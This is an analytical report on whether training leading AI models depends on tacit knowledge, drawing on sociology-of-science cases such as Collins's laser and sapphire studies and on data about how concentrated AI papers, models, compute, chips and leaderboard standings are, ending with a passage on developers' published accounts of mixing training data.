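# Who knows how to train leading AI models: concentration and tacit knowledge in deep learning

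## What is tacit knowledge, and why would training a neural network need it?

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice, or by working beside someone who has it, and that nobody has taught, or perhaps could teach, in writing. Riding a bicycle is the standard example. Most adults can do it, but very few could write instructions that would keep a beginner upright. The chemist Michael Polanyi brought the idea into the study of science in the mid-twentieth century, and sociologists have since used it to explain why laboratories so often fail to repeat each other's work from published papers.

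Tacit knowledge matters for artificial intelligence because a few companies train the most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models, and anyone who wants to match them has to work out how they do it. Know-how here means everything a team knows about getting a model to train well. Some of it is in published papers, and some is secret but would spread if an employee leaked the right document. If some of it is also tacit, the leaked document would help a rival less than one might expect, and the rival would have to hire experienced people or spend time making the same mistakes. Codification means turning know-how into text, code or software that others can use without meeting the people who developed it.

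### How developers make a large language model

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. It does this with a neural network, a very long chain of simple arithmetic operations that uses billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training is the search for good parameter values.

Engineers start by gathering web pages, books and computer code. They remove duplicates and junk, decide how much of each kind to keep, and split the result into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Then, in pretraining, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed and calculates the size of the error, called the loss. It uses calculus to find the direction to move each parameter to make the loss slightly smaller, moves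 them all a small step that way, and repeats the cycle over trillions of tokens.

A pretrained network continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers shape its behaviour in post-training. They train it on examples of good answers, collect judgements about which of two answers is better, and use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, such as writing code that passes its tests.

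At each stage somebody has to choose hyperparameters, the settings that the network does not learn from data. One is the learning rate, which sets how much the parameters change at each update. If it is too large, the loss can shoot up and never recover, and if it is too small, the run wastes weeks of computing. Other hyperparameters include the number of layers in the network and the amount of text the program processes before each update. These settings interact, so the best value of one depends on the others.

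A rule of thumb gives the size of the bill. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, in FLOP (floating-point operations), and it comes to about

6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token when the network makes its prediction, which is two operations, and working out how to adjust the parameters costs about four more. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 475 years for this. Ten thousand of them would need 17 days, if nothing went wrong.

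The estimate is rough, partly because it omits some of the arithmetic that relates distant tokens to one another. For networks that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, N should include only that fraction. The estimate also leaves out experiment compute, the computing power that a developer spends on trial runs and research rather than on the final run.

Everything in this outline is public, and a competent student can carry it out on a small scale. It is much less clear what else a team needs to know when N and D are large.

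### Lasers, sapphire and lard

Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge as "we can know more than we can tell". His motives were partly political. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, traces the idea to Polanyi's fear of state control over research. On this account, if science depended on personal knowledge, no government could possess that knowledge, and only people who had practised research could manage it.

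In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2001) defines tacit knowledge as knowledge or ability that scientists can pass on by personal contact but have not set out, or cannot set out, in formulae, diagrams or verbal instructions. This definition suggests that researchers can look for tacit knowledge by finding a technique that works in one place, watching others try to copy it, and seeing whether the documents are enough.

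Collins had already run that test on the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in 1968, kept it classified for two years, and announced it early in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, most of it for things a laser laboratory would own anyway, and someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members at length (*The TEA Set*, 1974).

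Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or a person moving between laboratories. Collins traced twelve such links, and four involved a fellowship, a student placement or a period of work at the source laboratory. Most links were between people who already knew each other, and one in North America existed because a scientist had been best man at a wedding. The person giving the help also needed to have built a laser. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one, and both failed.

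The written specification for the laser's electrodes was correct but misled people, because it didn't indicate which details mattered. A source laboratory supplied the electrodes' shape as a set of equations and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One laboratory could not manage it. Another British group roughed out the shapes with templates and a file, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

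Rivalry explains some of this. Collins describes scientists who showed visitors only half the apparatus, or who answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing. But the builders also did not fully understand their own device. One had four mutually contradictory theories of how it worked. More openness would probably not have helped a British group that built what it thought was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

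Seven laboratories can support only limited conclusions. Collins thought the case suited his thesis unusually well, because the field was new and much of the skill was visible in physical objects. He did not claim that building the device from written sources alone was impossible, since someone could always reinvent it. The literature was also improving. One later article gave scale drawings, machining instructions and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American university laboratory that set out to follow it still began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances.

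His second case concerned the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire. Q measures how long a material rings after a blow. Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had for some twenty years claimed values for sapphire of up to 4 × 10⁸ at room temperature. Physicists who wanted sapphire mirrors for gravitational wave detectors tried to repeat the measurement at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow got above about 5 × 10⁷.

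A Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow in 1998 and then hosted a Russian experimenter, whom Collins calls Checkhov, for another week, but neither visit produced a high Q. The team then spent three weeks testing a piece of sapphire that Checkhov had left behind, using 20 different suspensions. They reached a Q of about 2 × 10⁷, then learned by email that the piece had never been as good as he had said. They still believed him because they had watched him work. During his second visit, in June 1999, they measured a Q above 10⁸, and a member of the team later repeated the result at Stanford without a Russian present.

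They had learned small details of technique. The crystal hangs in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, and energy that leaks into the thread spoils the reading. Checkhov used fine silk where Glasgow had used steel piano wire, kept the thread very short, and greased it with lard or by running it behind his ear. Braginsky and two colleagues had mentioned pork fat in a book and printed a diagram with a short thread. But there are no words for the right amount of pork fat, and a reader could easily take the diagram for a schematic rather than a guide to the thread's length. Checkhov also pumped out the chamber for only half as long as the Glasgow team did. He could learn most of what he needed from a run in a rough vacuum, so he saved the best vacuum for the final measurement.

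The Glasgow physicists said that the main thing they learned was patience. They had tended to accept a figure after getting it several times in a morning, while Checkhov would keep measuring for days. Collins argues that knowing how hard a task is forms part of knowing how to do it, so papers should report how many attempts the first success took and how many each new sample takes now. Contact was not strictly necessary, though. An Australian group briefly reported an independent replication in July 1999, using tungsten wire.

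### Five kinds of unwritten knowledge

Collins drew on the sapphire case to classify what one laboratory can pass to another by personal contact. The model-training examples in the last column are illustrations, not reports of particular runs.

| Kind | Why the paper lacks it | What it might be in training a model |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed knowledge | The holder keeps back the tricks of the trade, or the journal has no room for them | A company does not publish the proportions of web text, books and code in its data |
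| Mismatched salience | A new task has countless variables, and the two sides attend to different ones, so neither the right explanation nor the right question comes up | A team explains its learning rate at length and never mentions the order of its data, which the other team has left to chance |
| Ostensive knowledge | Pointing, demonstrating or feeling conveys what words, diagrams and photographs cannot | An engineer sits beside a newcomer, watches the loss move, and points out which bumps are harmless |
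| Unrecognized knowledge | The holder does something important without realising it, and a visitor picks up the habit | A team always starts from the same old configuration file, and a forgotten setting in it keeps large runs stable |
| Uncognized or uncognizable knowledge | People do it without knowing how, as when they form sentences in their native language | A person who ranks answers for post-training can tell that one sounds wrong and cannot give the rule |

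Concealed knowledge is simply secrecy. Collins includes it because a visit reveals it along with the other kinds, though he says it has little philosophical interest. The distinction matters for how know-how spreads, because the holder of a secret could write it down at any time. Nobody has yet put the other four kinds into words, so there is no document to steal. Outsiders often can't tell whether missing knowledge is secret or unarticulated, because the paper omits it either way. Unarticulated knowledge can also become public or secret once someone notices it. A team that discovers the forgotten setting in its configuration file, for example, can publish the discovery or hide it.

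People disagree about whether anyone could ever articulate the last kind, uncognizable knowledge. Reductionists expect physics and chemistry to explain all human abilities one day, in which case uncognizable knowledge is just unrecognized knowledge that will take longer to articulate. Others hold that abilities such as language are irreducibly social. Collins reasonably sets the dispute aside, because new experiments will keep going through a stage in which nobody fully understands them.

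Collins describes four ways in which hard procedures become routine. People meet, and what was not obvious becomes obvious. Scientific understanding improves, and someone can now state what had been an unexamined habit. A skill spreads from person to person without being stated, until the whole community has it. Or somebody builds the skill into a machine. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the reaction biologists use to copy DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Now laboratories buy a PCR machine and train people to use it. Writing out the habit and building the machine are both codification in the sense used here. Later users still have a skill to learn, but it is a different and usually smaller one.

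### Can a technology be uninvented?

If a skill exists only in people, it can die with them. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if people stopped designing nuclear weapons, and no new generation learned from the old one, the weapons would in an important though qualified sense have been uninvented. The physics textbooks would survive, but anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to go through something like the original process of invention instead of just copying it.

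MacKenzie (1996) reprints the article in *Knowing Machines*. Some of its evidence is historical. The first plan for Los Alamos, the American wartime weapons laboratory, provided for fewer than 50 people, because leading physicists thought there would be little left to do once the material was available. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered around 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had not foreseen. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories. By then designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines, but they still insisted that the programs did not replace judgement. They had an interest in saying so, but they gave a specific reason, which was that the programs relied on approximations and needed checking against real tests.

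The spread of nuclear weapons gives the argument its best support but also shows its limits. Soviet designers had a spy's detailed description of the first American test device, top political priority and some of Europe's best physicists. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they set out to copy that device and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. They spent much of that time producing fissile material in a country devastated by war, so missing skill can't account for all four years. Dennis adds the case of a second American weapons laboratory, founded in 1952, which had access to everything Los Alamos had written down but failed in its first two tests. It was also trying deliberately unfamiliar designs, so missing skill may not be the only reason the tests failed.

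The Nth Country Experiment seems at first to refute this. In the spring of 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California asked three physicists with new doctorates and no knowledge of nuclear weapons to design one from the open literature. They worked part-time and submitted a design in 1967. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), a weapons designer eventually told them that it would have worked. According to the National Security Archive, which has published the declassified records, the experiment's conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon.

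Two features of the experiment weaken the refutation. Nobody built the weapon, and MacKenzie and Spinardi locate much of the tacit skill in construction. Also, when the three wanted to know how a test would turn out, they described it in writing, and anonymous, experienced designers calculated the result. So the newcomers had no teacher, but they did get feedback from people with the judgement they lacked. Nautilus concludes that the limiting factor was access to material, not know-how, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from an exercise that ended on paper. The exercise does show that capable outsiders can get from public knowledge to a plausible design in about three years, which would be surprising if a strong version of the tacit knowledge thesis were true.

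MacKenzie and Spinardi had already conceded most of what the experiment supports. They list three reasons for caution: later builders know that the task is possible, they can draw on skills from neighbouring industries, and they might find a cruder route than the large programmes took. The remaining claim is that a lack of tacit knowledge delays a programme. MacKenzie compares the need for tacit knowledge to friction, and Dennis similarly expects its absence to cause more early failures and make a programme slower and more expensive, but not to stop it. This weaker claim looks well supported, and it is the one worth applying to AI.

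### The case for and against in deep learning

One reason to expect tacit knowledge in deep learning is that no accepted theory can predict a finished model's abilities from its network design, dataset and hyperparameters. Developers can forecast the loss of a large training run reasonably well using scaling laws, which are curves fitted to smaller runs and extended to larger ones. But these curves apply to a recipe that somebody has already made to work, and developers can't reliably infer from the loss what the model will be able to do.

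The cost of large training runs makes this worse. The Glasgow physicists could try 20 suspensions in three weeks, but nobody tries 20 versions of a run that occupies ten thousand chips for 17 days. Teams therefore learn as much as they can from small runs before attempting the large one, much as Checkhov did his early trials in a rough vacuum. Somebody then has to judge which lessons from the small runs will hold in the large one, and people plausibly learn to do that by having got it wrong before.

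Mistakes can also be hard to notice, because a training program with an error in it may still run to the end and produce a model that is somewhat worse than it should have been. In the same way, a badly greased thread gives a low Q and not an error message. A team that doesn't know how good the result ought to be may accept it. Published scores from a rival help, as the Russian figures helped Glasgow, because the team can at least see from them that it should keep looking.

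The opposing argument starts from the fact that code can be copied perfectly. The laser builders had to make their own apparatus from descriptions, whereas a programmer can receive the program itself, with every setting, including those whose importance nobody has noticed. A file can therefore carry the kind of unrecognized knowledge that, in Collins's Glasgow case, took a visit to pass on. Software has no equivalent of the banister rail, because the copier never has to guess at a tolerance. MacKenzie counts computer files as explicit knowledge because people can store and transfer them without meeting. Training runs also produce detailed numerical logs, chips are commercial products that behave much the same everywhere, and thousands of people practise the same craft on small models at little expense.

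That argument is strong for repeating a training run but weaker for doing a new one. A copied program contains the choices that suited one model, one dataset and one cluster of machines. If any of these changes, someone has to know which settings to change with it. The weapons laboratories could also copy their simulation programs perfectly, and their designers still thought it mattered a great deal who used the programs. Perfect copying also helps only people who have the code. When a company doesn't share its training code, secrecy is the first obstacle, and outsiders can't tell how much difficulty would remain after a leak.

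The two views lead to different expectations. If tacit knowledge matters a lot, groups with money, chips and every published paper should still struggle for a long time, and they should tend to succeed after experienced people arrive, as happened with the laser. If it matters little, papers and released code should be enough, and outsiders should catch up about as fast as they can buy computing power. If rivals are slow until a particular method becomes public and quick afterwards, they were probably held back by a secret.

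## How concentrated is the development of leading AI models?

Testing those expectations about who succeeds in training a leading model requires some idea of how many companies do. The answer depends heavily on what one counts. Three companies released more than 40% of the models that a widely used database lists as notable for 2025. Five companies own about 70% of the world's AI chips, and only one of them is among those three. But in a ranking where people vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them, the top thirty models have almost the same score.

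### Research papers

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) measures concentration by authorship. It examines how the rise of deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers, changed the mix of authors on 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences were on AI, and the other 47 covered subjects such as algorithms and mobile computing.

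They dated that rise to the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs competed to recognise objects in photographs. A neural network trained on graphics processors (GPUs) won, which the organisers called unexpected. Because hardly anyone had planned for this, Ahmed and Wahed treated it as a natural experiment and used generalised synthetic control. This method estimates the trends shared by the 47 other conferences, measures how closely each AI conference followed them before 2012, and projects how many papers each AI conference would have had without the 2012 result. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual and projected numbers.

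| Group of authors | Estimated change after 2012 (papers per AI conference per year) | Average across all 57 conferences (papers per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | +44 | 23 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 | 67 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | No clear change | 35 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | No clear change | 32 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 | 20 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 | 22 |

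One passage in the paper gives a loss of 8 for the universities ranked 201–300, but the table and introduction both give 14. Ahmed and Wahed also describe the loss for the lowest group as 25%, which they calculate by dividing by the average in the last column. That average includes small conferences and early years. AI conferences were much larger by the late 2010s, so the proportional loss was probably smaller than 25%.

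The effect on large technology firms' publications was small until 2014 and reached about 180 papers per conference in 2019. Without the ten largest technology firms, the increase for all firms was about 20 papers instead of 46, and large firms outside technology showed no increase. Most of the growth came from papers written with universities, mainly the top 50. Firms gained about 41 papers per conference this way and 8 on their own.

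The basic finding held up under several checks. Ahmed and Wahed found no effect when they assumed that the shock had come in 2009, or that it had hit software engineering conferences. When they split the credit for each paper among its authors, the gains at the top shrank by about half, and universities ranked 51–200 also lost ground.

Their explanation for the divergence is less secure. They attribute it partly to unequal access to computing power, citing a text analysis in which large technology firms published more on deep learning than universities did. But deep learning also became commercially valuable in those years, so firms had good reason to hire researchers and publish regardless of what chips they owned. The study's design shows that AI changed after 2012 in a way the rest of computer science didn't, but it can't separate the effect of computing power from the effects of money,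 data or people.

Ahmed and Wahed argue that deep learning is poorly codified, partly because researchers still have a limited understanding of why it works, and that it therefore spreads with more difficulty. Experienced people would then matter more than in other parts of computer science. The two suggest that firms and elite universities write papers together because the firms have chips and data and the universities have scientists with tacit knowledge. This is an early statement of the tacit knowledge thesis for AI, but it rests on other people's remarks about the field. Their own data are not a test of it, since the paper counts would look much the same if the universities had supplied only extra labor.

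A count of papers also leaves out any company that stops publishing its methods, even if its models keep getting better.

### Notable models

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, counted 95 notable AI models for 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, universities produced one, collaborations between companies and universities produced five, and other kinds of organisation produced two. The count uses a database kept by Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles data on the field. Epoch's staff choose the models for advancing the state of the art, for historical importance or for citations.

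Of the 95 models, OpenAI had 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic 7 and xAI 5. The top three developers had 42 (44%) and the top five had 54 (57%). A common way to summarise the whole distribution is to square each developer's share, add the squares, and divide one by the sum. For the twenty organisations that Stanford HAI lists, the result is about ten, so the field was as concentrated as one with ten developers with equal shares.

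In these figures, an organisation gets full credit for a model it made jointly, so the same model can count more than once. Tsinghua University has four models on the list and the University of Illinois has three, although only one model that year came from academia alone. The top three organisations therefore helped make at most 44% of the models.

Epoch's selection could also bias the count, because its staff can only list models they notice, and a modest release by OpenAI probably attracts more attention and citations than an equally good one by an obscure laboratory. The count also gives a small, cheap variant the same weight as a flagship. OpenAI's count of 19 against Anthropic's 7 mostly reflects how often the two companies release models, and doesn't mean that OpenAI is nearly three times as good at training them.

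The totals also differ between versions of the chapter. The PDF, which uses a copy of the database from 12 February 2026, lists 50 notable models for the United States and 30 for China. Stanford HAI's web page for the same chapter gave 59 and 35 in November, probably because Epoch keeps adding older models as well as new ones. The ratio between the countries is about 1.7 either way, but a revision of fourteen models could easily erase the drop in the yearly total that the PDF reports, from 98 in 2024 to 95 in 2025. The company shares have probably shifted as well.

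The top three companies' 44% share of notable models in 2025 was not unusual. Stanford HAI credits Google with 191 notable models between 2014 and 2025, Meta with 86 and OpenAI with 59, for a total of 336 out of roughly 800, or 42%. Choosing the top three separately for each year cannot give a lower share, so the leading three must have averaged at least 42% over the period. The leading companies have changed, however. Meta had only three notable models in 2025, and Microsoft, fourth over the whole period with 42, is not among the twenty organisations listed for that year.

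### Training compute

One way to avoid the weighting problem is to look only at large training runs. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) took 650 notable models and kept those whose training compute was in the top quarter for their period. Academic laboratories made about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams working entirely within companies made around 81%.

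The gap was widest for models that learn from unlabelled data, as language models do in pretraining. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one. The largest such model from a team led by academics, a protein model called ProtT5-XXL, ran on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and still used less than 1% of the compute of the largest industrial model.

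Besiroglu and colleagues point to engineering, as well as a lack of money, as a reason for the gap. Running thousands of chips together requires specialists in splitting a model across machines. The tools for doing so were immature and often custom-built, and engineers sometimes had to deal with hardware failures by hand. Doctoral students working alone or in small groups rarely have colleagues who do this work. If this is right, giving universities more chips would close only part of the gap, because some of it comes from a shortage of skill.

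These historical figures are hard to extend to the present. Companies still account for the largest training runs in the 2026 AI Index, but several leading developers no longer disclose the size of their models or datasets. Epoch then has to estimate training compute from the hardware or from the arithmetic described earlier (6 × N × D). If neither is possible, it can guess the compute from a model's benchmark scores. Those guesses are adequate for drawing a trend, but they can't be used to measure how efficiently a developer used its compute, because they are already based on the model's scores. Stanford HAI warns that the apparent lead of American over Chinese models in training compute can't be fully substantiated for recent years.

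So training compute shows clearly that universities fell out of the race. It is much less helpful for ranking the companies that stayed in.

### AI chips

Chips are easier to track than training runs because the companies that make and buy them report sales and spending. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was about two-thirds, up from around 60%. The level appears uncertain by several points, but the share rose in both estimates. Google is the largest owner of the five, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

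Chip ownership is a poor guide to who can train a leading model. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. Microsoft and Amazon own enormous numbers of chips and have in-house laboratories, but Epoch considers those laboratories much less advanced than Google's or Meta's. Epoch's estimates of Chinese computing power leave out smuggled chips, and Chinese companies can also rent capacity abroad.

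Who uses the chips matters more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers use, in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their chips' peak speed).

| Developer | Computing power used, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
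| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The figures include serving customers as well as research and training, so they overstate what goes into making models. The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap almost entirely, and nobody outside Google knows how it divides its chips between DeepMind, search, advertising and cloud customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) also covers only American developers so far.

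The five central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The share this represents depends on how many chips were running worldwide, and therefore on how long companies take to install them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. The five developers would have used 38% or 51% of that total, respectively. Epoch judges the share to be "probably still under half", which seems reasonable. The rest goes to smaller developers, recommendation systems and many other uses.

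That share is likely to grow. OpenAI's computing power increased about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, roughly quadrupling each year, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. Epoch gives a simple illustration. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% and keep quadrupling while the world keeps tripling. After t years their share is

20% × (4/3)ᵗ,

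which comes to 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. Nobody should treat this as a forecast. Long before 84%, the two companies would be buying most new chips, and their growth could not outrun the growth in production. But they have kept spending. In Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending on compute reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone and was growing about fourfold a year, against threefold for OpenAI. Their customers help to pay for this, and China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of the two companies' combined AI revenue.

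A company with plenty of computing power doesn't necessarily have the best use for it, and it can also quickly transfer access to its chips to another company. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, presumably because it thought the rent was worth more than what it could do with the chips itself.

### How close are the best models?

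If few companies could train a good model, one would expect their models to be far ahead of everyone else's. On one popular ranking they are not. Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It converts the votes into Elo scores, the system used in chess. When one model has d more points than another, its expected share of the votes between them is

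1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's general ranking in the last week of November 2026 with 1527 points, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by a Chinese technology news site. Meta's best model had 1512 and Anthropic's had 1507. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the highest-ranked Chinese model, in 22nd place with 1488, and the model in 30th place had 1482. By the rating formula, voters would prefer the first model to the thirtieth only 56% of the time. The margins of error among the top ten run from 3 to 10 points, so many of the individual ranks aren't meaningful.

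It is harder to say whether developers have been converging. According to the United Nations University, the AI Index found six developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, within 25 Arena points of one another in March 2026. But Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) gives the top American model a 2.7% lead over the best Chinese one that month. If the percentage refers to Arena, where scores are around 1500, the lead would be about 40 points, and the six developers couldn't all have been within 25 points of one another. Stanford HAI publishes the index, so its figure is the safer one. The lead in late November was 39 points, which suggests the gap had hardly changed in eight months.

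Models' scores differ much more on tests with graded answers. SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, tested 19 models in November 2026 on agentic coding, mathematical reasoning, handling very long texts, following instructions and avoiding invented facts. HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026) reports scores of 73.6 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 71.8 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and 61.5 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. Xiaomi's two models scored about 35.

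Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that combines several benchmarks into one index, found a similar pattern in late October. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. Anthropic's best model scored 58 and OpenAI's 57, while Google's best scored 50. The top open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, was Moonshot's, with 46, although Moonshot had not yet released the weights. The gap between open and closed models grew from 3 points to 12 in this edition of the index, but the edition also replaced several tests, and 60% of the index now relies on questions or answers that developers can't see. Trailing developers may have been training on material close to the old public questions, or the new tests may be harder. In either case, the earlier gap probably understated the leaders' advantage.

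Votes and tests probably give different results because all thirty models can answer many of the questions people bring to Arena well, which leaves voters to choose on style. Arena's ranking for building web pages supports this, since the first model led the thirtieth by 185 points, enough to win 74% of the votes between the two. OpenAI had no model in the general top ten but four in the web-page top ten. A claim that the leading models are nearly equal therefore needs to specify the task.

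The lead changes hands often. Within weeks of the October index, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place, and then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed it with a score of 65, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports. But the lead stayed among the same few companies.

Below the leading developers, new ones keep arriving. In 2022, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues) already listed eleven large models from a range of institutions. Ganguli and colleagues thought scaling laws had encouraged developers to enter the field, because being able to predict a model's loss makes it less risky to pay for a large training run. They still counted access to engineering talent among the barriers, along with cost.

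In the AI Index counts for 2025, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax are among the top twenty organisations, though none had enough models to make the top twenty for 2014–2025. In 2026 the phone maker Xiaomi and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, neither on the 2025 list, reached Arena's top thirty for web pages. IT之家's table for mid-November has models from six Chinese developers in that top thirty: Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Baidu, Xiaomi and Tencent. A week later, IT之家 reported that Alibaba's new Qwen4 Max had entered in ninth place. Some of these companies are not new to AI. Baidu, for example, has been on the notable list for years.

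Chinese developers produced nearly a third of the notable models of 2025, even though five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power. Rented chips may have helped some of them, but the ability to train a respectable model has spread well beyond the companies with the most hardware. The rankings don't show how the newcomers gained this ability. They might have learned from papers, hired experienced people, or trained on the outputs of the leaders' models.

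### Is concentration rising?

| Measure | Direction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Papers at AI conferences | Rose from 2012 to 2019, in favour of large technology firms and elite universities | Good for the trend, weak on its cause |
| Industry's share of notable models | Rose over the past decade to 92% in 2025, so there is little room left | High |
| Top three companies' share of notable models | No clear rise | Moderate, because the counts are unweighted and subject to revision |
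| Large training runs | Moved from universities to companies by 2022, with no reliable trend among companies since | High for the first part |
| Ownership of AI chips | Rising | Fairly high |
| Use of AI chips by the leading developers | Rising for OpenAI and Anthropic, unclear for the rest | Moderate |
| Scores in blind votes | Roughly stable in 2026 | Moderate |
| Scores on hard tests | A few companies are well ahead, but the tests changed too recently to give a trend | Low |

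Computing power and the money to pay for it are becoming more concentrated, while the number of developers with a usable model is growing. Both can happen because building a model that does well in blind votes takes far fewer resources than leading on the hardest tests. Perhaps three or four companies are at the very top, depending on the test and the month. Anthropic reached that group with less computing power than OpenAI and probably less than Google DeepMind, so ranking at the top does not depend only on computing power.

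## What do the teams know that their papers leave out?

If computing power alone doesn't decide who trains the leading models, know-how probably explains part of the difference. The leading companies publish little about how their training runs went, so the best evidence comes from less advanced developers who wrote down what went wrong in theirs.

Meta trained OPT-175B in the winter of 2021–22 to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes the result, and Meta also released the team's logbook. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers a run on about sixteen times as many chips. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) explains how the company, best known for hosting open models, trained a small one of its own, SmolLM3. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) is an operations report on the cluster that trained Solar Open, a Korean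 model.

| Model | Year of account | Parameters | Chips used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 2022 | 175 billion | 992 Nvidia A100 |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | Up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | 3 billion | 384 Nvidia H100 |
| Solar Open | 2026 | 102 billion, of which each token uses a part | 480 Nvidia B200 |

These accounts share a bias because they include only what somebody managed to write down, which leaves out the most deeply tacit knowledge. But they do show what each team still had to find out after reading everyone else's papers.

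### Choosing and mixing the data

Developers have to divide a fixed number of training tokens among English web text, other languages, code and mathematics. Hugging Face published its exact split for SmolLM3. For most of the training, the data was 75% English web text, 12% text in other languages, 10% code and 3% mathematics.

The Hugging Face team departed from published advice on how much code to train on. Aryabumi and colleagues had recommended 25%, because code seemed to improve a model's reasoning in general. The team started there, but scores on English tests dropped significantly, so it cut the share to 10%. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) put the balance between language and code tasks at 15–25% code. All three figures may be right for the models behind them. A developer with a different model can start from the published numbers but has to run the tests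 again.

The share for mathematics was only 3% because the team had just 54 billion tokens of suitable text, and a larger share would have meant training on it more than five times. Someone who copied the recipe without knowing this could easily mistake the 3% for a finding about how much mathematics a model needs.

Developers also change the data mix during a run. Meta added non-English text, mathematics and recent web pages to Llama 3's training data, and cut back on sources that turned out to be poor. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists these changes but not how large they were. Hugging Face's staff added better mathematics or code data when scores in that area stalled, and saved their best data for the end, when it has the most influence. They write that no universal rule determines when to switch. In earlier projects, they had tried automated methods for choosing proportions, which did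 no better than careful manual tests.

Seemingly minor details can matter too. According to *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a set of course slides from Argonne National Laboratory, the way engineers pack documents into training sequences changes the loss. If they feed in one dataset after another instead of sampling every batch from the whole mixture, the model forgets earlier material, and the order of the data becomes another hyperparameter.

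Liu and colleagues tried to measure how much such choices matter across 92 open models. They predicted each model's test scores from its parameter count and number of training tokens, then added information about its design and data. This improved the predictions by 3–28%, depending on the test. The evidence is correlational, and developers who choose data well may do other things well too. It also covers only what developers disclosed, and relatively few had released their full training data.

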